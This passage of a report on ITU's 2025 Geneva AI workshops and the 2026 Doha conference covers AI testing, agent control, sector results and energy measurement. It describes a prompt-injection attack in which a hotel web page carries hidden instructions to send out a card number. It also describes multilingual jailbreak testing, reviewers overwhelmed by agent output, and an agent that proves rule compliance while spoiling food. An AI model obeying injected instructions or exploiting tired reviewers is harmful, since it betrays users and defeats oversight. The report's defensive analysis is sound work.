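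At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced that its official name would now be "super intelligence", according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) dates the American amendments to Resolution 214 to 25 October. They would have put the new name into the resolution and removed references to shared concerns. According to CircleID, they would also have prohibited ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. African states, European states, Arab states and Australia each proposed modest changes, as did China, India and Vietnam in a joint proposal.

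The prohibition would have undermined the central argument of the Geneva meetings, that standards and governance belong together. ITU itself groups the two, listing "Standards and Policy" as one of the three pillars of its AI work.

The conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which record the conference's decisions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the agreed priorities, and the headline in ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) announces "consensus on AI". ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public can't yet check what happened to the American amendments. The announced priorities fit either outcome, because ITU could write technical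 standards for security and interoperability even under a ban on governance work.

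## Workshop findings on testing, AI agents and sector uses

Much of the workshop programme in Geneva dealt with security and interoperability, which ITU's members made priorities for AI standards in Doha sixteen months later. The workshop chapters are more concrete than the roundtable notes. Speakers described specific tools and protocols, and several gave figures for systems already in use.

### Testing

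A company choosing a chatbot to handle insurance claims often gets little more than vague assurances about the product. One of the two chapters on testing compares this to an imaginary conversation at a car dealership, where the dealer says a car is probably the fastest, meets all the regulations and has amazingly low running costs. Real car buyers can look up top speeds, stopping distances and safety ratings from independent testers. Where figures exist for AI products, ITU adds, they usually describe the underlying model and not the whole product.

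The workshop's remedy is a "quality index", a set of indicators for each use. For the insurer, these might include the share of claims the chatbot decides correctly, the cost per claim, and how often it reveals another customer's data. A developer could also use the index to decide when to stop testing and release the product. Creating such an index is harder than the car comparison suggests, because most cars do much the same job, whereas a claims chatbot and software for landing drones need quite different tests. Someone also has to decide how many wrongly rejected claims are acceptable.

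Testers also lack a common vocabulary. ISO, IEEE, ITU and others use only partly overlapping terms for risk, control and evidence. Even ISO has more than one definition of risk. Its risk management guidelines define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while its guide for writers of safety standards, published with IEC, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A bank using the first definition could list lower profits as an AI risk, which would make little sense to a safety inspector using the second. Participants proposed an open glossary that maps existing terms onto each other, with standards bodies checking the result.

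Reproducing a test result is hard partly because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on average, and two laboratories each test it on a different random sample of 100 such requests. The standard error of each result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so one laboratory could easily report 87% and the other 93%. With 10,000 requests each, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and a 6-point gap would suggest that the laboratories had run different tests, for example by wording the instructions differently or using different versions of the model.

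As an example of joint testing, ITU cites an exercise by Japan and the UK on whether safeguards against harmful output work in languages other than English. This is probably the exercise the two countries led with Singapore, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) gives fuller results. Testers from eight countries and the EU gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages that included Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards.

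The safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English. A language model and human annotators both graded the answers and sometimes disagreed, so part of the gap may be due to a grader reading some languages less well than others. ITU notes that countries can also have different risk thresholds, so testers who agree on what a model wrote may still disagree on whether it failed. With open-weight models, another laboratory can repeat the exercise on exactly the same system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the network's next exercise examined how to test AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

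A commercial AI service may change before anyone can repeat a test of it. Speakers in Geneva said that models now update weekly, so annual certificates are soon out of date. Many models change less often, but a service that did update weekly would change about 50 times before its certificate expired. Some organisations run rolling audits instead, though they seldom share the data. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI wants to connect existing laboratories under a common protocol, so that a test in Nairobi would count equally in New York. A certificate could also name the version tested and expire when the developer changes it, but someone would then have to pay for many more tests.

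Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, presented a more ambitious idea called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), which would make the chips in AI data centres enforce rules directly. Because nobody knows which rules will be appropriate in a few years, the chips would accept new ones through a secure channel. Governments or companies would agree on a rule and sign it cryptographically, and the chips would reject any rule without the required signatures. A rule might limit how many chips can work together on one training run without a licence.

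FlexHEG is still a research concept and would not affect chips already in use. A chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time to try to break the protection. A chip can also count computations much more easily than it can detect a dangerous answer. Governments would have to agree on who holds the signing keys, which may be harder than building the chips.

On 9 July, participants split into three groups to discuss skills, standards and institutions. The skills group reported that access to models is limited and unequal, and that emerging economies often lack the institutions to test them. Participants agreed to continue the dialogue and proposed technical reports on test environments, protocols and risk management. They suggested an ITU focus group, a temporary body open to non-members, as one place for the early work. ITU's summary gives no authors or deadlines for the reports.

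ITU already had some evaluation standards. Recommendation F.748.44 covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, and F.748.46 defines the general capabilities of AI agents and methods for evaluating them. Another ITU group is drafting a benchmark for AI that controls robots. Workshop participants complained of a lack of unified standards, but part of the problem may have been that few people use the existing ones, since a benchmark makes products comparable only if developers run it and publish their scores.

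### How to control an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and uses software tools to pursue a goal. At the security workshop, speakers described an agent as a language model plus some ordinary code. They argued that designers should use the model for tasks that need judgement and the code for rules that must apply the same way every time. This argument seems to come from Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant, whose diagram accompanies it.

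For example, an agent that books business travel might use a model to read an employee's request, compare hotels and pick one. Separate code would then check the price against the company's limit and add the payment details, which the model never sees. A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to send the card number to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The model couldn't send the number because it doesn't have it, but it could still book a bad hotel within the price limit.

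The hotel also needs to know whom the agent works for and what it may do. People often deal with this by sharing a password, which lets the software do anything they could do themselves. Speakers wanted narrower permissions that people can trace and revoke. For the travel agent, this could work as follows:

1. The company gives the agent a signed credential that identifies the employee it represents.
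2. The employee authorises it to spend up to €800 on hotels in Geneva until Friday.
3. The agent passes a smaller permission, for one night at up to €300, to a second agent that makes the booking.
4. The hotel checks the chain of signatures and asks whether the permission is still valid.
5. If the employee cancels the trip, both agents lose their authority to book.

The hotel has to trust whoever issued the credential. Such trust is simple to establish inside one company but much harder on the open web, and some speakers warned against using a single solution for both. Participants also called for "agent cards", which would list an agent's abilities and origin. The cards would support existing protocols such as MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Credentials and agent cards help to establish who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't make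 an agent competent.

Someone still has to check AI agents' work, and workshop participants heard a warning of a coming "crisis of review", in which agents can't be trusted to review themselves or each other and the people responsible can't keep up. A manager who spends five minutes on each decision can check 96 in an eight-hour day, while a group of agents could produce thousands. The manager then either delays the work or approves everything unread, and competitors who approve everything unread will be faster. Attackers can exploit this by sending so many requests that tired reviewers stop reading them.

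The proposed solution is to set constraints before the agent acts. People would build an auditable model of the system in which the agent works, then define what counts as safe within that model. The agent would have to provide evidence that its actions meet the definition. Civil engineers similarly use physics models, load limits and design files. Companies, which now tend to treat agents as employees with vague tasks and a lot of freedom, would instead treat them as regulated contractors with exact specifications.

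Having an agent prove that it followed the rules seems promising where people can write the rules down precisely, and speakers cited software that already checks compliance with tax and building codes. The weakness is that a proof can miss harms that the model of the system leaves out. In another workshop example, a smart-home agent switches off the refrigerator to save energy. If its model of the house includes electricity but not food, the agent can prove that it followed every rule even though the food spoils. Some speakers preferred to vary the amount of human oversight, with automatic approval for low-risk decisions and human review for the rest, but then someone has to sort the decisions correctly.

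### Whether to standardise agents now

In the identity session, some participants wanted to start a formal process at once, with many kinds of organisations agreeing on requirements. Others wanted to let several architectures develop and see where industry converged. The fragmentation of identity systems for humans could be a reason to start early, but an early standard might lock in a poor design.

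The keynote speaker used the Cynefin framework to consider when to set standards for AI agents. The framework classifies situations as chaotic, complex, complicated or clear, depending on how well people understand cause and effect in them. The speaker considered standards premature in chaotic situations and somewhat early in complex ones, with the best opportunity coming when a field moves from complex to complicated. The speaker placed agents between chaotic and complex, which seems to favor waiting, but in its takeaways from the same talk, ITU concluded that it is the right time to start security standards for systems of several agents.

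The two positions are compatible if the early work is limited to shared terms and a general model. Speakers compared this with OSI, the seven-layer model of computer networks that standards bodies developed about 40 years ago. The comparison also supports some caution, because engineers still use the OSI layers to explain networks, but most of the detailed protocols written for OSI lost to the internet's protocols, which people were already using.

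Delaying standards also carries risks, because attackers won't wait and countries may set their own. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that China had already issued national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact. The case for early work is probably strongest for identity and permissions, where incompatible systems would be expensive to reconcile later.

ITU-T Study Group 17, the security committee that ran the workshop, decided to start work on the security of AI agents. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) of the group's December 2025 meeting lists agents first among the hot topics. At that meeting, the group also began a technical report on how to evaluate agents' security. In April 2026 it created a team for AI security, called Question 16. According to ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), the group had 25 projects related to agents by the end of its June meeting,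 17 of them new. One of the new projects began as *Proposed new work item on X.aaia-sec* (2026), which China Telecom had submitted with China Mobile and ZTE weeks earlier.

None of the 25 was a finished standard by then. Members had "determined" one text, on security requirements for AI systems in general, meaning they thought it ready for governments to consider before a final decision. With 25 projects under way, some duplication seems likely. The study group asked the IETF, which writes the internet's protocols, to point out overlaps with its own work and to consider a common way of identifying people and agents.

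In July 2026 ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents. The group reports to Study Group 17, and ITU wants it to develop definitions, reference architectures, and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of agents. Continuous assessment would suit changing models better than an annual certificate. ITU scheduled the first meeting for Paris in November and the second for Geneva in January 2027.

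Identity standards won't address every risk that speakers raised in Geneva. One such risk is that agents may interact in ways nobody foresaw. ITU's summary gives the example of traffic-light agents and self-driving cars that pursue conflicting goals and make congestion worse, which could happen even if every agent had a valid credential and stayed within its permissions.

### Results from particular sectors

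The other sessions covered health, disaster management, telecoms, AI on local devices, energy, cars, countries' readiness for AI, agriculture, women's leadership, virtual worlds, brain-computer interfaces and robots. A quantum track covered sensing, communication, computing and the threat to today's encryption. Presenters often gave impressive figures, but ITU's summaries omit most of the detail needed to judge them. Four cases show how much the evidence varies.

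The Norwegian telecoms company Telenor reported that AI had cut energy use by 4% in its radio access network, the part that connects phones to antennas. The software forecasts traffic and powers down components when demand is low. ITU's summary includes no comparison group or published study and doesn't identify what the system replaced. A simple timetable that switches off the same components every night might save nearly as much. Telenor could test this by running the two methods on similar antennas for a few months.

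A saving of 4% is at least plausible. Speakers on another panel, which included China Mobile's chief scientist, reported savings of over 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year across more than 5 million base stations, or about 200 kilowatt-hours per station. A station that draws a steady kilowatt uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, so the saving would be only about 2%.

Abris, the company that presented the LetzFarm advice platform, reported a 15% increase in yields and a 20% reduction in crop losses for 2,000 farmers in Trinidad and Tobago. ITU again gives no comparison group and cites no study. Good weather could raise everyone's yields, and farmers who sign up for an app may be more willing than their neighbours to try new methods. If yields on similar farms without the app had risen by 12% in the same season, only about 3 percentage points of the increase could be attributed to the app. Offering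 the app to a random half of interested farmers first would give a much better estimate of its effect.

PrevisIA, a tool from the Brazilian research institute Imazon, forecasts deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images, roads and other data. Its presenters reported 73% accuracy for 2021 to 2024 within a radius of 4 kilometres. A circle of that size covers about 50 square kilometres, which leaves an inspector a lot of forest to search. The accuracy is also hard to judge without a baseline, and ITU's summary cites no study for it. According to the same presentation, 95% of deforestation occurs within 5.5 kilometres of a road. A forecast that marked all land that close to a road would therefore capture nearly all deforestation, but would cover far too much land to be useful.

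The 95% figure appears to come from a 2014 study by Barber and colleagues, who also counted land within a kilometre of a river. PrevisIA's forecasts are also hard to evaluate because prosecutors use them to stop illegal clearing, and when they succeed, the forecast looks wrong. A fair evaluation would have to compare areas where prosecutors acted on the warnings with similar areas where they did not.

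Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the strongest evidence of the four. It reported 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 82% fewer to cyclists and motorcyclists over more than 50 million miles. Waymo researchers published matching figures in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for the company, but outsiders can at least examine their method. Baidu, which shared the panel, claimed a tenfold safety improvement over human drivers, but ITU's summary doesn't explain how Baidu measured this.

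### Measuring AI's energy use

Speakers at the energy workshop did not measure the same things. Harvard researchers reported that 403 large American data centres cause more than 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, put AI's share of world electricity use at about 0.3%. These figures can't be used to check each other, because Harvard's covers emissions in one country and includes data centres' work other than AI, while Nvidia's covers AI's electricity use worldwide.

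ITU also describes the Harvard total as 1.1% of US "electricity-related emissions", which is probably a mistake. US power plants emitted roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, and the Harvard total of 52 million tonnes is nearly 4% of that. It is about 1.1% of the carbon dioxide from all US energy use, including cars and heating.

A speaker from the bank HSBC listed several reasons why AI footprints are hard to compare. Companies draw the boundaries of their calculations in different places, often leave out water and cooling, underreport emissions from making the hardware, and rely on estimates where they could use meter readings. A made-up example shows how much the boundaries matter. Suppose a chip uses 1 kilowatt-hour to answer a batch of questions, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour:

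| What the company counts | Reported emissions |
|---|---|
| The chip's electricity | 0.40 kg |
| The same, plus 20% for cooling and other overhead | 0.48 kg |
| The same, plus 0.10 kg for making the hardware | 0.58 kg |
| Electricity only, offset on paper by renewable energy contracts | 0 kg |

All four figures describe the same work, so a company could switch from reporting the figure in the third row to the one in the first and announce a cut of almost a third without saving any energy. Nvidia's claim that answering questions with language models has become 100,000 times more energy-efficient in a decade raises similar doubts, because it depends on which chips, models and tasks the company compared.

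The Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that inference, the use of a finished model, accounts for 80% to 90% of AI computation, so a footprint that covers only training would miss most of that computation. University College London reported that small models built for one task can use over 90% less energy than large general ones. A fair comparison would also require checking that both do the task equally well.

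A standard could require companies to report electricity, cooling, water and hardware separately for a stated task, without settling which boundary is best. Readers could then add up the parts they care about. ITU has a method for assessing the environmental impact of the whole digital sector, Recommendation L.1450, but assessing AI requires figures for individual models and services. According to ITU (2025), its environmental study group was still developing standards for AI's emissions and energy efficiency that November. ITU now also has a focus group on AI and energy.
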